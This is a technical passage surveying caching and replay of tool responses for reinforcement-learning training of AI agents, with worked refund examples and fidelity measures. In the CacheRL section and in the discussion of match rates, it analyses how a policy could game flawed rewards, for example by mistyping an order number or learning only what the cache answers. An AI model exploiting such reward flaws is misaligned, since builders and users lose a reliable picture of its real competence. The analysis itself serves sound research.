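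### Recording a website

Websites are a natural place to try replay because a browser communicates with them in separate requests and responses, which a program can store in pairs. These are sent over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to agent training. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated on real websites how to answer them with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers cached the HTTP traffic to create what they called a "reproducible offline approximation" of each site.

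One difficulty is that browsers seldom send exactly the same request twice. Scripts on the page add the current time or a session token, a string that identifies one visit. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, describe a system from Apple that finds and removes these volatile parameters automatically:

1. An agent that runs on a 32-billion-parameter model browses the real site, and the system records all HTTP traffic with every parameter.
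2. The system plays the session back and lists the requests that match no recording. It compares each one with similar recorded requests to see which parameters have changed.
3. It creates rules for that site, which remove the volatile parameters from web addresses, headers and submitted data. The remaining parts form a normalized key. For unimportant requests, such as those that collect visitor statistics, it writes artificial responses.
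4. It cuts the network connection and plays the session again, so every response has to come from storage.
5. It keeps the session for training only if the agent still completes the task.

For example, the request `/search?q=lamp&page=2&time=1764930000` might get the key `/search?q=lamp&page=2`. If a rule also removed `page`, an agent that clicked through to the second page of results would see the first page again.

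Normalization can't supply information that was never in the request. A browser may send identical requests for `/basket` before and after a visitor adds a lamp. Features that run inside the browser, such as drop-down menus, can still work because the recording includes the page's scripts.

Kar and colleagues took their tasks from InstaV3, a collection that covers 146,000 websites, and ended up with 15,600 cached environments and tasks. The last step of the process ensures that each site has at least one working route to the goal, but a policy that clicks a different link may request a page that nobody recorded.

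Even when every request finds a match, the replayed page may not behave like the live one. In *Web Execution Bundles*, Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured this error for security and privacy research, where people replay archived websites to study how they behaved. The team saved traffic from popular sites in two common archive formats, HAR and WARC, then replayed 8,150 sites and counted how often page scripts called certain browser functions that handle styling and messages between parts of a page.

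The counts on replay differed from those of the live visit by an average of 13.9% with HAR and 13.3% with WARC. Only 54% of the counts matched exactly, and most of the others were too low. Sites with Cloudflare's bot protection tended to make fewer calls on replay, probably because their scripts had no live server to exchange data with. One advertisement remained a static logo on replay, but the live page had loaded a full ad after a few seconds. Some counts were too high, which Hantke and colleagues attribute to the lack of network delay.

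WebREC, the paper's own tool, differed from the live visit by only 0.7%, but it is a modified browser that logs what the scripts do during the live visit for researchers to read later. It doesn't replay anything an agent could interact with, so the 13% figure is the relevant one for training environments. That figure is still a rough guide to what an agent would notice. A missing advertisement lowers the count without affecting most shopping tasks, though it may make the page a little easier to use than the real one.

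### What agents learn from cached websites

Training on replayed sites seems to help. Kar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. They compared reinforcement learning on cached sites alone with reinforcement learning on synthetic sites alone. A coding agent wrote the synthetic sites, which are small working websites that save changes such as items in a basket. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved on live websites in one attempt.

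| Benchmark | Before any training | Cached sites only | Synthetic sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, varied websites | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| WebTailBench, less common tasks | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop, online shopping | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

Some of each gain probably comes from the supervised stage, so the table overstates the effect of the sites. Neither cached nor synthetic sites are clearly better on DeepShop, where they differ by 1.6 points and the synthetic result has a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three repetitions. Synthetic sites did better on the other two benchmarks, but they had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web because Kar and colleagues chose the skills these sites exercise by analyzing attempts at that benchmark's tasks.

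The synthetic-only scores are the same as those of the finished model, Weblica-8B, and early attempts to mix the two kinds of site brought no further improvement. Weblica-8B averaged 35.6% over the three benchmarks with a single attempt of 30 steps, while the best open-weight competitor, MolmoWeb-8B, averaged 42.4% with at least 100 steps. Weblica-8B reached 47.6% when a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded.

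Kar and colleagues describe their cached sites as static snapshots that give a narrow, partial view of the live web. The snapshots don't change as the real sites do, and they don't capture the full complexity of dynamic applications. The coding agent's synthetic sites were meant partly to provide stateful tasks, which are hard to obtain by caching. In *MintAct*, a later project at Apple, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of site but took all 10,000 of their web tasks for reinforcement learning from the synthetic ones. They don't report a comparison that would explain the choice, but they mention that the synthetic sites cover stateful interactions.

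### Matching the whole history

For tools that change the environment's state, the key has to represent that state, which it can do by including every earlier call. Kumar and colleagues built TVCACHE on this principle, mainly to save time. While a tool compiles a program or runs tests, the processors assigned to that rollout sit idle. On average, tools took 7% of rollout time for database queries, 12% for questions about videos and 43% for tasks in a Linux terminal. Much of this work is repeated, because rollouts of the same task often begin with the same calls.

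TVCACHE keeps a tree of calls for each task. Every node stores a call, its arguments and its result, so the path from the root to a node is a complete history of calls from the starting state. Some nodes also store a *snapshot*, a copy of the sandbox saved immediately after the call. The sandbox is the isolated machine, database or folder in which a rollout's tools run.

The tree below shows the refund task after three rollouts, with the tools running on a stateful fake:

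```
start
└─ get_order(1182)              refunded: 0
   ├─ issue_refund(1182, 40)    succeeded      [snapshot]
   │  ├─ get_order(1182)        refunded: 40
   │  └─ send_email(customer)   sent
   └─ issue_refund(1182, 65)    succeeded
      └─ get_order(1182)        refunded: 65
```

In the first rollout, the agent looks up the order, refunds $40 and looks up the order again. The tree starts empty, so the system executes all three calls and stores the results.

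The second rollout begins with the same lookup and gets the stored result. It then refunds $65, which no earlier rollout has done. The system searches for the *longest matching prefix*, the longest path from the root that matches this rollout's history, and finds only the lookup. That node has no snapshot, so the system opens a fresh sandbox, repeats the lookup there and executes the refund. The second lookup is also new on this path, so the system executes it.

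The third rollout looks up the order, refunds $40 and emails the customer. Its first two calls match the tree, so the system returns their stored results. The email has no match, but the node before it has a snapshot. The system *forks* the snapshot, or makes a separate copy of it, and executes only the email in that copy. The original remains unchanged for other rollouts.

The call `get_order(1182)` now appears at three nodes with three different results, each correct for its own history. A cache keyed only by the tool and its arguments could store just one of them.

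Snapshots take time and memory, so TVCACHE saves one only when executing the call again would take longer than saving and restoring the sandbox. Compiling a large program would justify a snapshot. A refund in a small fake would run too quickly to justify one, and the example includes it only to show the mechanism. When the number of stored sandboxes exceeds a limit, TVCACHE deletes the branches that seem least likely to be useful.

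| Workload | Share of rollout time spent on tools | Average hit rate | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43% | 14 to 25% | Median call 3.4 to 6.9 times faster |
| Database queries | 7% | 33% | 6.5 milliseconds for a hit, instead of 56.6 |
| Questions about videos | 12% | 64% | One third of the tokens for calls to OpenAI's models |

A hit is a call that the system answers with a stored result. The hit rate rose during training as the trees grew, and exceeded 70% in the video workload.

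The largest speedup came when a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the harder terminal tasks. The median call became 6.9 times faster, falling from 18.7 to 2.7 seconds. Stored results can't explain that drop, because only about 14% of calls in that run were hits and the median call was not one of them. The paper's appendix attributes most of the gain to sandboxes that the system prepares in advance, so that a rollout doesn't have to wait for one to start.

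The expected speedup that Kumar and colleagues calculate for database queries also needs correcting, from 2.9 times to about 1.4. If 33% of calls are hits that take 6.5 milliseconds and the rest still take 56.6, the average is about 40 milliseconds. The 2.9 apparently comes from multiplying the 8.7-fold speedup of a hit by the hit rate.

Rewards followed nearly the same curve with and without the cache in all three workloads, as expected from a cache that returns only results from an identical history. A few wrong responses wouldn't noticeably change the curves, so the matching rule is a better reason to trust the cached responses.

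TVCACHE still needs a working environment that the builder controls. When no history matches, that environment has to execute the call, and the builder must be able to start it from a known state. If the refund tool were connected to a live payment company, a rollout that left the tree at a node without a snapshot would make the system repeat the earlier calls, including any real refunds.

### When matching can skip a call

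A key that includes the full history is safe but stricter than necessary. Suppose a fourth rollout refunds $40 without looking up the order first, then calls `get_order`. The order is in the same state as in the first rollout, but the histories differ, so the system finds no match.

Kumar and colleagues prove that matching can ignore read-only calls if two assumptions hold:

- The output of a call depends only on the current state of the sandbox and the call's arguments.
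- Every tool that the developer has marked as read-only really leaves the state unchanged.

Removing a call that changes nothing does not affect the state after any other call. Two rollouts that make the same state-changing calls in the same order therefore reach the same state, however many lookups they make, and the same next call returns the same output in both. The key now needs to include only the earlier state-changing calls and the current call. The fourth rollout's lookup has the same key as the first rollout's second lookup, so the system can return the stored $40.

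This helps most when few tools change the environment. In the video workload, only the tools that load and preprocess a video do. The other four answer questions, retrieve captions or find scenes, and rollouts can call them in any order and still match a recorded response. For terminal commands, TVCACHE assumes by default that every call may change the environment, since it is hard to tell from a command what it will modify.

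Business software can easily break the second assumption. Opening an email often marks it as read, so a tool called `read_message` changes what `list_unread` returns next. A developer who labels tools by their names would mislabel `read_message`. The first assumption fails when a response depends on something outside the sandbox, such as the time of day, or when the tool makes random choices. In the video workload, one tool writes captions with an OpenAI model, which might describe the same scene differently on another call. A stored caption is still a legitimate response, but every rollout with the same history gets the same one.

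Argument wording causes a different problem, because two questions with the same meaning but different words produce separate nodes in the tree. For this reason, the video tools that accept free-text questions had the lowest hit rates, while the caption tool, which takes scene numbers, had a higher one. SynthAgent's simulator, described earlier, avoids this by matching calls on their meaning, but it ignores state when it does so.

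### Leaving out the arguments

*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser key. Its agent receives a post with an image and text, decides whether it is real or fake, and identifies the kind of deception. The agent has nine tools, including web search, detectors for AI-generated images and a model that describes pictures. Before training, a stronger model made five attempts at every training post with the real tools, and the system recorded the tools' outputs. During reinforcement learning, the environment looks up a recorded response by the post and the tool name alone.

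Replaying recorded responses is correct for most of the tools because the agent doesn't choose any arguments. Each tool automatically receives the image, the text or both, so a call consists only of the tool's name. The tools also don't change anything, so earlier calls don't affect the output. There are at most nine different calls for each post, so five recorded attempts were enough to cover every call the policy made. The time per training sample fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds.

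The set-up also provides some evidence that an agent can learn well from replayed responses. After supervised fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model identified the kind of deception in 59.6% of test posts. Reinforcement learning with the cache on another 2,000 examples raised this to 70.4%, while more supervised training on the same 2,000 raised it only to 59.8%. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning on live tools, so it doesn't show whether replay reduced accuracy.

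The match is imperfect for some tools, such as the Google and Wikipedia searches in the set, whose results change over time. Li, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that tools with changing outputs or free-form arguments would need more precise matching and a record of cache versions.

With fixed arguments, the agent also learns when to search but not how to write a query or improve one that found nothing. This may be a sensible simplification for a misinformation detector, provided the tools work the same way after training.

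The same key would be dangerous in the refund task, where much of the work is choosing the arguments. If the agent mistyped the order number as 1128, the environment would return order 1182 and the rollout would continue without an error. A $65 refund would return the recorded confirmation for $40. Unless the grader checked the arguments separately, training would reward calls with wrong arguments as much as correct ones. *CacheRL* (2026) describes a compromise that first looks for the exact tool and arguments, then falls back to a match on the tool. The exact match returns the right response for correct calls that were recorded, but the fallback can still hide a wrong order number.

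### Logs cover only the actions someone took

Even with a good key for matching requests to recordings, a recording contains only the result of the action that was taken. If the shop's log records that an employee refunded $40 on order 1182, it shows how the payment service responded to that amount, but not how it would have responded to $400. Competent employees rarely make that mistake, so the log may contain no examples of the error message from which an agent could learn to avoid it.

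Research on news recommendation has dealt with a simpler form of this problem, in which replay can be proved correct. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to test new methods of choosing articles for Yahoo's front page without trying them on visitors. It treats the choice as a *contextual bandit*, a form of reinforcement learning with only one step. The algorithm sees some facts about a visitor, chooses one of K articles, and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The log records whether the visitor clicked on the article that Yahoo displayed, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on one of the others.

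The replay method goes through the log one visit at a time and runs the new algorithm on each visitor's details. If the algorithm chooses the article that Yahoo displayed, the method counts the recorded reward and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, the method discards the visit and leaves the algorithm unchanged.

Discarding data in this way might be expected to bias the result, but it doesn't if the visits are independent samples from the same population and the original system chose its articles uniformly at random. The displayed article then matches the algorithm's choice with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor is or what that person would click. For a fixed policy that would earn an average reward of g per visit:

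expected reward counted per logged visit = g / K

expected share of visits kept = 1 / K

The ratio of the two is g, the reward the policy would earn with live visitors. The paper's theorem also covers algorithms that learn as they go.

Collecting T usable visits takes K × T logged visits on average, where K is the number of articles available. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at any moment, so the method would keep about one visit in 20, or 2 million of the 40 million in the log. Li, Chu and colleagues compared the results with those from a separate group of visitors who had seen the tested policy's choices on the live site. The click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for each of the ten days.

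The guarantee is weaker when the world changes during the test. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and that its click rate falls over that time. An algorithm that receives only one visit in 20 has far fewer chances to learn about a story before it disappears than it would on the live site.

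Agent training is harder in two ways. First, the recordings seldom come from random choices, and usually show what a capable agent or employee decided to do. Second, one call in a rollout can affect the response to the next, so a usable recording has to match the agent's choices at every step. If there were five possible calls at each step and the recorded agent chose at random, a given sequence of ten calls would match about once in 9.8 million recordings (5¹⁰). *Offline Eval*, a set of lecture slides on extending replay to longer tasks, notes that a method that accepts or rejects whole episodes could discard many samples when episodes are long.

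In practice, the odds are much better than that, because the agent in training often resembles the agent that made the recordings. Suppose each call independently has a 90% chance of continuing a recorded history. The agent then stays within the recordings for 10 calls in 35% of rollouts, for 20 calls in 12%, and for 50 calls in 0.5%. Combining many rollouts into a tree and skipping read-only calls both improve the chance at each step. TVCACHE can execute any call that still has no match, but an environment that consists only of recordings needs another way to respond.

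## Requests that were never recorded

A policy in training makes some requests that were never recorded, and even a small share of these misses affects most long rollouts. If each call independently has a 95% chance of matching a recording, every call matches in only about 36% of 20-call rollouts (0.95²⁰).

A training step of 1,024 such rollouts would produce about 1,024 misses, spread over about 657 of the rollouts. Keeping 90% of the rollouts free of misses would require a match rate of about 99.5%.

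Misses tend to cluster, because an agent that has left the recorded route usually makes more unrecorded calls. For the same number of misses, more rollouts therefore have none at all than this calculation predicts. But match rates are often far below 95%. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stored more than 250,000 responses from ten travel tools to test agents that plan group trips. In tests of four models, only 38 to 67% of calls matched a stored one.

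Full coverage is possible when the agent has few choices, as with the misinformation detector that Li and colleagues trained.

### Why the match rate changes during training

The match rate depends on the policy as well as on the recordings. At any point in a rollout, it is the total probability that the policy assigns to recorded calls. With the same cache and travel tasks, 37.7% of GPT-5.1's calls matched a recording, compared with 66.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Training changes the policy, so the match rate of a fixed cache can change a great deal during a run.

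The cache hit rate often starts relatively high because builders first train the policy to imitate the attempts that filled the cache. Reinforcement learning then samples calls with some randomness and reinforces those that lead to above-average rewards, whether or not anyone recorded them. For example, a refund assistant might learn to check a customer's earlier orders before issuing a refund, which is sensible but produces requests that the log doesn't contain.

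Rollouts can also get longer. *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions about images by searching the web, and the average number of search steps rose from 2.27 to 4.28. If each step had a 95% chance of matching a recorded response, this increase alone would reduce the share of rollouts without a miss from about 89% to 80%.

Some features of training instead keep the policy close to the recorded requests. Many methods penalize the policy for moving far from its starting model, which keeps it closer to the log but also limits what it can learn. If misses lead to low rewards, training also pushes the policy back toward recorded calls. The agent then learns which requests the cache can answer, which raises the match rate but is of no use in production.

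### Five ways to answer a miss

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp also mentions an earlier order, 1175, and the agent looks it up. In the real shop, that order contains a $30 mirror, which the shop refunded last month, but nobody recorded a lookup of the order.

| Response to the miss | What the refund assistant gets | What training may teach |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | "No such order" or "lookup failed" | Don't look up earlier orders |
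| End the rollout | Nothing, and no chance to refund the lamp | Don't look up earlier orders, if the reward is 0 |
| Call the live service | The mirror, with its refund | The right lesson here, but a missed `issue_refund` would move real money |
| Return the nearest recorded answer | Order 1182 again, with the lamp and the rug | Ignore order numbers that don't match |
| Have a language model write an answer | A plausible order, perhaps with no refund | Act on invented facts, and perhaps refund the mirror twice |

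**Returning an error** keeps invented facts out of the rollout. The wording matters because "no such order" is false, while "lookup failed" only makes the service look unreliable. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for returning errors in *Firefly*. They had a strong language model explore 993 real tools that need no login and keep no state between calls. A language model then wrote tasks whose answers came from the recorded results. They reason that a call far outside the recordings is unlikely to be necessary, because each task already has a recorded solution.

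When a call exactly matches a recorded one, their environment replays the stored response. For near matches, a language model can select a stored response to a call with the same meaning, or write a new response if the difference is minor, such as a request for another file format. If the recorded calls are too different, the agent gets an error. The table shows the outcomes of 124,765 calls during evaluations of the base model and 15 later versions.

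| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Exact match, real response | 33.1% |
| Same meaning, real response | 18.4% |
| Response written by a language model | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

The paper reports that 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent, excluding errors, were exact copies of real ones. About 52% of all calls received a real response.

A call can be useful without being necessary, and an environment like this one penalizes agents that take a valid route nobody recorded. In successful attempts, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the calls behind the reference answer. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed from the cached ones in a major way. Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that the simulator doesn't leak answers, but the same pattern would appear if agents failed because reasonable alternative calls returned errors. Training still taught something general, since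 a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 28.1% to 41.5% on held-out tasks in the same simulator and also improved on three public benchmarks.

**Ending the rollout** is simple, but its effect on training depends on how the builder scores it. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts look up order 1175, and all 16 would succeed with the real shop. If the eight ended rollouts earn 0 and the rest earn 1, the advantages are −1 and +1, so training discourages a harmless lookup. If the builder discards the eight ended rollouts instead, the other eight have equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from the group.

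Discarding was harmless in the news experiment described earlier, where the logged choices were random. Here, discarding removes every attempt that makes the unrecorded lookup. If that lookup helps the agent avoid mistakes, training cannot reinforce it.

**Calling the live service** gives the most accurate answer to a read-only request, but it brings back some of the cost, delay and rate limits that replay was meant to avoid. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a search agent at Tencent. If a normalized search request exactly matches a stored one, the cache returns the stored result at once. Any other request goes to the live web. All the parallel workers read from the same stable copy of the cache, and periodic refreshes keep its pages from going out of date.

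Live fallback works for web search because a search doesn't change the web. In the refund task, live responses could contradict recorded ones. The agent might receive a recorded confirmation of the $40 refund, then look up the customer's refunds in the live shop and find none for the lamp, because the live shop never issued it. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by executing unmatched calls in a sandbox with the same history, which requires a working copy of the service.

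**Returning the nearest recorded answer** works better for searches than for looking up records. Similar search queries often have similar results, but requests for orders 1175 and 1176 may concern different people despite being nearly identical. In *MTA-Agent*, the environment converts the text of requests to vectors and compares the agent's request with the stored ones. It returns the most similar entry if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.75 (vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1). Otherwise, it returns a tool error.

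Peng and colleagues also ran a comparison that is missing from much of the work on replay. They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model with replayed tool calls and another with real ones, using the same dataset, then tested both on six search benchmarks. The average score was 36.6% before training, 46.3% after training with replay and 48.7% after training with real calls. Replay produced about four-fifths of the gain from real calls, without search fees. The difference varied across benchmarks, with replay slightly ahead on one but 5.6 points behind on the project's own test set.

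The builders removed failed calls and most empty results from the cache. This keeps old outages from being replayed, but the agent rarely sees a search that works and finds nothing. An unusual query returns either results recorded for a different query or an error. In the paper's agent design, two failed calls in a row end the search, so two such errors would force the agent to answer with whatever it had already found.

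**Having a language model write the answer** lets every rollout continue, but it has the general weaknesses of model-simulated services described earlier. Giving the model similar recordings can make the format more realistic and supply some facts. The recordings won't show whether the shop has already refunded the mirror in order 1175 unless one of them includes that information.

### Trusting the answer less after a poor match

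*CacheRL*, from researchers at Accenture, accepts imperfect responses and adjusts the reward for them. Its cache contains 40,850 calls to 1,185 tools, taken from existing agent conversations. When the policy makes a call, the environment tries three kinds of match in order:

1. An *exact* match has the same tool and arguments. About 50% of calls have one.
2. A *fuzzy* match is the most similar recorded call by Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two calls share divided by the number of distinct elements in both. About 17% of calls get this response.
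3. A *best-effort* match is any stored result for the same tool. The remaining 33% of calls get one.

Fuzzy matching would help little with a lookup of order 1175. If it compares whole words and numbers, every lookup of another order shares the tool name and the argument name but not the order number, so all of them are equally similar.

At first, only about 1% of calls matched a recording exactly, because an indexing error hid recordings with identical arguments. Nearly all the responses were approximate until the researchers found the error. The environment still returned something for each call, so the rollouts could continue, and only the low match rate revealed the problem.

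The system also *masks* the tool text during training. The policy reads each tool response, but only the words the policy wrote, including its tool calls, affect the weight update. Without a mask, training would also teach the policy to produce tool responses, which the environment supplies.

Masking doesn't protect the policy from wrong information. In one example from the paper, the agent asks for the weather in San Francisco and a fuzzy match returns the weather in San Jose. The agent converts the temperature correctly but gives a wrong answer. An ordinary reward would penalize the agent for the bad match.

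CacheRL therefore combines two scores:

R = α × answer score + (1 − α) × process score

GPT-5 produces the answer score by comparing the final answer with a reference. Fixed rules produce the process score, which rewards valid tool names, written reasoning, a non-empty answer and a variety of tools. The weight α depends on the worst match in the rollout, so a single best-effort response reduces the weight of the answer score for the whole rollout.

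The answer score averaged 0.34 and the process score 0.94. The third column below applies the formula to a rollout with those two scores, and the last column gives the average rewards the paper reports.

| Worst match in the rollout | α | Reward with average scores | Reported average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Fuzzy | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Best-effort | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

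Rollouts with worse matches earn higher rewards. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so a rollout can gain an advantage by making a call that the cache can't answer properly. With an average process score, an exact-match rollout needs an answer score above 0.84 to beat the 0.88 of a typical best-effort one. GPT-5 marks answers from 0 to 5, so only full marks would be enough, and 7.4% of answers received them. A refund assistant could earn more by mistyping an order number than by looking up the right order and giving a mediocre answer. Comparing each rollout only with others that have the same kind of match would remove this incentive, but some groups would be very small.

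Removing the adjustment reduced the final validation reward from 0.779 to 0.645, a drop of 17.2%. The paper treats this as proof that the adjustment protects learning from errors in the cache. But the validation reward combines answer and process scores, so changing their weights can change the reward even if the agent stays the same. The project's history suggests that this happened. The version before the adjustment peaked at 0.614. The next version, whose only listed change was the new weighting, scored 0.711 before its first step of reinforcement learning. Much of the 17% difference may therefore come from more generous scoring.

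In the same experiment, half the rollouts failed and the validation reward fell to 0.542 when only exact matches were allowed, so the system clearly needed some response to a miss. Reinforcement learning added little. The model scored 0.756 after supervised fine-tuning alone, only 3% below the full system, and its score hardly changed over more than 200 training steps. The researchers conclude that the quality of the cached responses limits performance and recommend live tools as the next step.

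The cache is a plausible cause, but the reward may be another. An average process score of 0.94 leaves almost no room for improvement, and that score dominates the reward whenever the match is poor. The experiment also used a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. Peng and colleagues gained almost 10 points with replay, so reinforcement learning on approximate matches can work, at least for search.

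CacheRL's headline figure of 92% process accuracy comes from a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on 1,000 examples, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Process accuracy is the correctness of the tool calls, scored separately from the final answer. On 20 multi-step tasks in ACEBench, a test of tool use, the model scored 92.0%, compared with 88.8% for the original model and 94.3% for GPT-5. On 30 multi-turn tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 69.5% and the original 69.4%.

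### Whether to store an invented answer

Once a language model has written a response, the builder can discard it, keep it in a separate log or add it to the cache. *GroupTravelBench* uses a separate log. When a call has no exact match, the system finds the eight most similar recorded requests and gives them to a language model with their responses and a description of the tool. The model writes a response in the same format. The system saves this response in a file of missed calls and never adds it to the main cache, so the cache holds only real responses. Researchers can later send the missed requests to the real services and add the true answers.

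Cheng and colleagues compared this arrangement with live calls for four models. Both versions checked the cache first, so they differed mainly in how they handled misses. GPT-5.1 made about 12 calls per task and missed on more than 60% of them, yet its plans scored 7.21 for group satisfaction with simulated answers and 7.14 with live ones. The differences were similarly small for the other three models.

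Good simulated answers may therefore be enough to compare agents on average. The result is weaker evidence that they are good enough for training. Average scores can hide errors in individual responses, and at most 12% of any model's plans passed all the validity checks, so a wrong train time may not affect the scores. These models also hadn't trained against the simulator. A policy that makes millions of calls to it has many more chances to find invented answers that happen to raise its reward.

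In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) store simulated responses in the cache alongside real ones for reuse. Their environment covers 50,011 tool interfaces. Fixed rules first check that the requested tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. The rules also inject occasional errors, such as rate limits and network failures, so that the agent can practice handling them. If a valid request has no stored response, a 14-billion-parameter model writes one. The researchers fine-tuned this model on real request-response pairs from a collection of 241,949.

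A 4-billion-parameter agent trained in this environment completed 31.9% of tasks on ToolBench, a benchmark of API use, after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 49.7%. The gain is much larger than in CacheRL, but it doesn't isolate the effect of storing simulated answers, because the agent also received a detailed reward for planning and for the order of its calls.

| System | Response to a miss | What it stores |
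|---|---|---|
| WeAgent-MMSearch | A live web search | Successful real results, for later versions of the cache |
| GroupTravelBench | A language model's answer, based on eight similar recordings | The answer, in a separate log that the agent never reads |
| ParaAgent | A fine-tuned model's answer, after a rule check | The answer, in the same cache as real responses |

Storing an invented answer makes the environment more consistent, as SynthAgent's shared list of calls does, and the builder pays to generate the answer only once. If the stored answer lists an unrefunded mirror in order 1175, every later attempt that makes the same lookup gets the same answer. *PhGPO* (2026) also caches simulator outputs to make training more stable. Its cache key includes the task, the user's request, the arguments and a shortened history. The shortened history could leave out an early refund that should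 change the result of a later lookup.

The simulator in *GroupTravelBench* doesn't store its answers, but the same request should normally produce the same answer because the simulator always chooses the most likely words and works from a fixed set of recordings. Answers to related requests can still conflict. A lookup of order 1175 might give one delivery date and a list of the customer's orders another, because neither response is among the examples used to generate the other.

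Once invented responses are added to the cache, a match no longer means that the real service gave the response. If half of all calls match a real recording and another quarter match a stored invention, the match rate is 75%, but real recordings still cover only 50% of calls. CacheRL's adjustment would fail in such a cache, since an exact match with an invented order would receive the full answer weight.

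Errors can also spread if the simulator uses cached entries as examples, because it will base new inventions on old ones. If someone later records the real order 1175, an exact-match lookup may still return the invented version. When an agent refunds the mirror, a builder who reads the rollout can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the shop or followed a false record.

Most of these problems go away if every entry is labeled with its source and date. The environment can then reuse invented answers within one task, give real recordings priority, show the simulator only real examples, and report the two match rates separately. For read-only tools, a builder can also send the most frequent unrecorded requests to the real service between training runs and replace the invented answers with recordings.

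## What fidelity means and how it is measured

The builder of a cache can report what share of its answers came from the real service. No such figure exists for a stateful fake or a simulator, and even a genuine recording can be wrong for the current state. Builders therefore need some measure of *fidelity*, which is how closely a training environment matches production. Running tasks without errors isn't enough because, as Li and colleagues point out in their survey of environment engineering, an agent may be able to carry out a task in an environment whose interface or workflow differs from the real one.

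### Three kinds of fidelity

People use "fidelity" to mean that a stand-in's responses look like the real service's, that its stored data changes in the same way, or that a policy earns the same score with either one. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the next.

*Response fidelity* means that a simulator's answers look like the real service's, with the same fields, formats and plausible values. It is the easiest property to test because testers don't need to see the service's database. In one published measure, the Web Turing Score, a language model tries to tell synthetic web environments from real ones. A simulator has response fidelity without state fidelity if it answers "refund succeeded" in exactly the shop's format but leaves the order's refunded total at 0. Liu and colleagues found many such cases in the EnvSimBench tests described earlier.

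*State fidelity* means that the same call, made in the same situation, changes the stored data in the same way. Suppose the refund fake accepts and rejects the same refunds as the real shop and updates every order correctly, but returns different error messages. When the agent tries to refund $40 and only $25 is still refundable, the fake returns a message with the refundable amount, while the shop returns only an error code. A policy might correct the amount after the fake's message but give up after the shop's code. It would then succeed more often in training than in production, even though the fake has perfect state fidelity.

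*Policy fidelity* means that a policy earns the same score with the fake as in production. The fake doesn't have to resemble the real service closely, and one whose customers are all called "Test User" may be adequate for refunds. Equal scores can also be a coincidence. If the fake wrongly rejects a valid refund in 5% of tasks, and the real payment service times out in a different 5%, a policy that gives up after any error loses 5 points in both. A policy that learns to retry after a timeout regains those points only in production, so a claim of policy fidelity applies only to particular policies.

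Simulated customers raise the same problem. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the RealUserSim project compared simulated users with real ones on five aspects of communication, such as style and pacing, and deliberately left out what users decide. In common agent tests, the simulated user can't abandon the goal. A refund assistant that needs twenty messages to settle a complaint might do well in such a test but lose many real customers.

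### The gap in scores

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply a measure from robotics to language-model agents:

G(policy) = score in simulation − score in production

Both scores use the same metric. If the refund assistant completes 80% of its tasks in the training environment and 65% in production, G is 15 points. A positive gap means the training environment makes the policy look better than it is. For example, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants scored substantially lower with simulated users trained on real conversations than with the usual, overly cooperative ones. The gap can also be negative, for instance if the fake rejects valid requests.

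Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources, which correspond to the parts of the environment's mathematical definition.

| Source | What differs | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent sees | The fake's `get_order` lists every past refund. The real one lists only the ten latest events, so an old refund may be missing. |
| Action | What the agent can do | Training offers one refund tool. Production also has a tool for store credit and an outdated refund tool with a similar name. |
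| Transition | What happens after a call | The fake completes a refund at once. The real refund stays pending for two days and may then fail. |
| Reward | What counts as success | The grader accepts a correct refund after any number of calls. The shop loses the customer if the assistant takes too long. |

Separating transition errors from observation errors helps with repairs. If a refund is missing from a response, the builder has to check whether the database lacks it (a transition error) or the tool failed to display it (an observation error).

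Their measured example is an observation gap. Most tests of tool use have English instructions. Real users write in many languages, but the tools still expect English values. In a multilingual study by Luo and colleagues, models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in an argument in the user's language. For example, a refund tool might accept "damaged" as a reason but reject the Chinese word for it. The table shows the share of tasks with errors.

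| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

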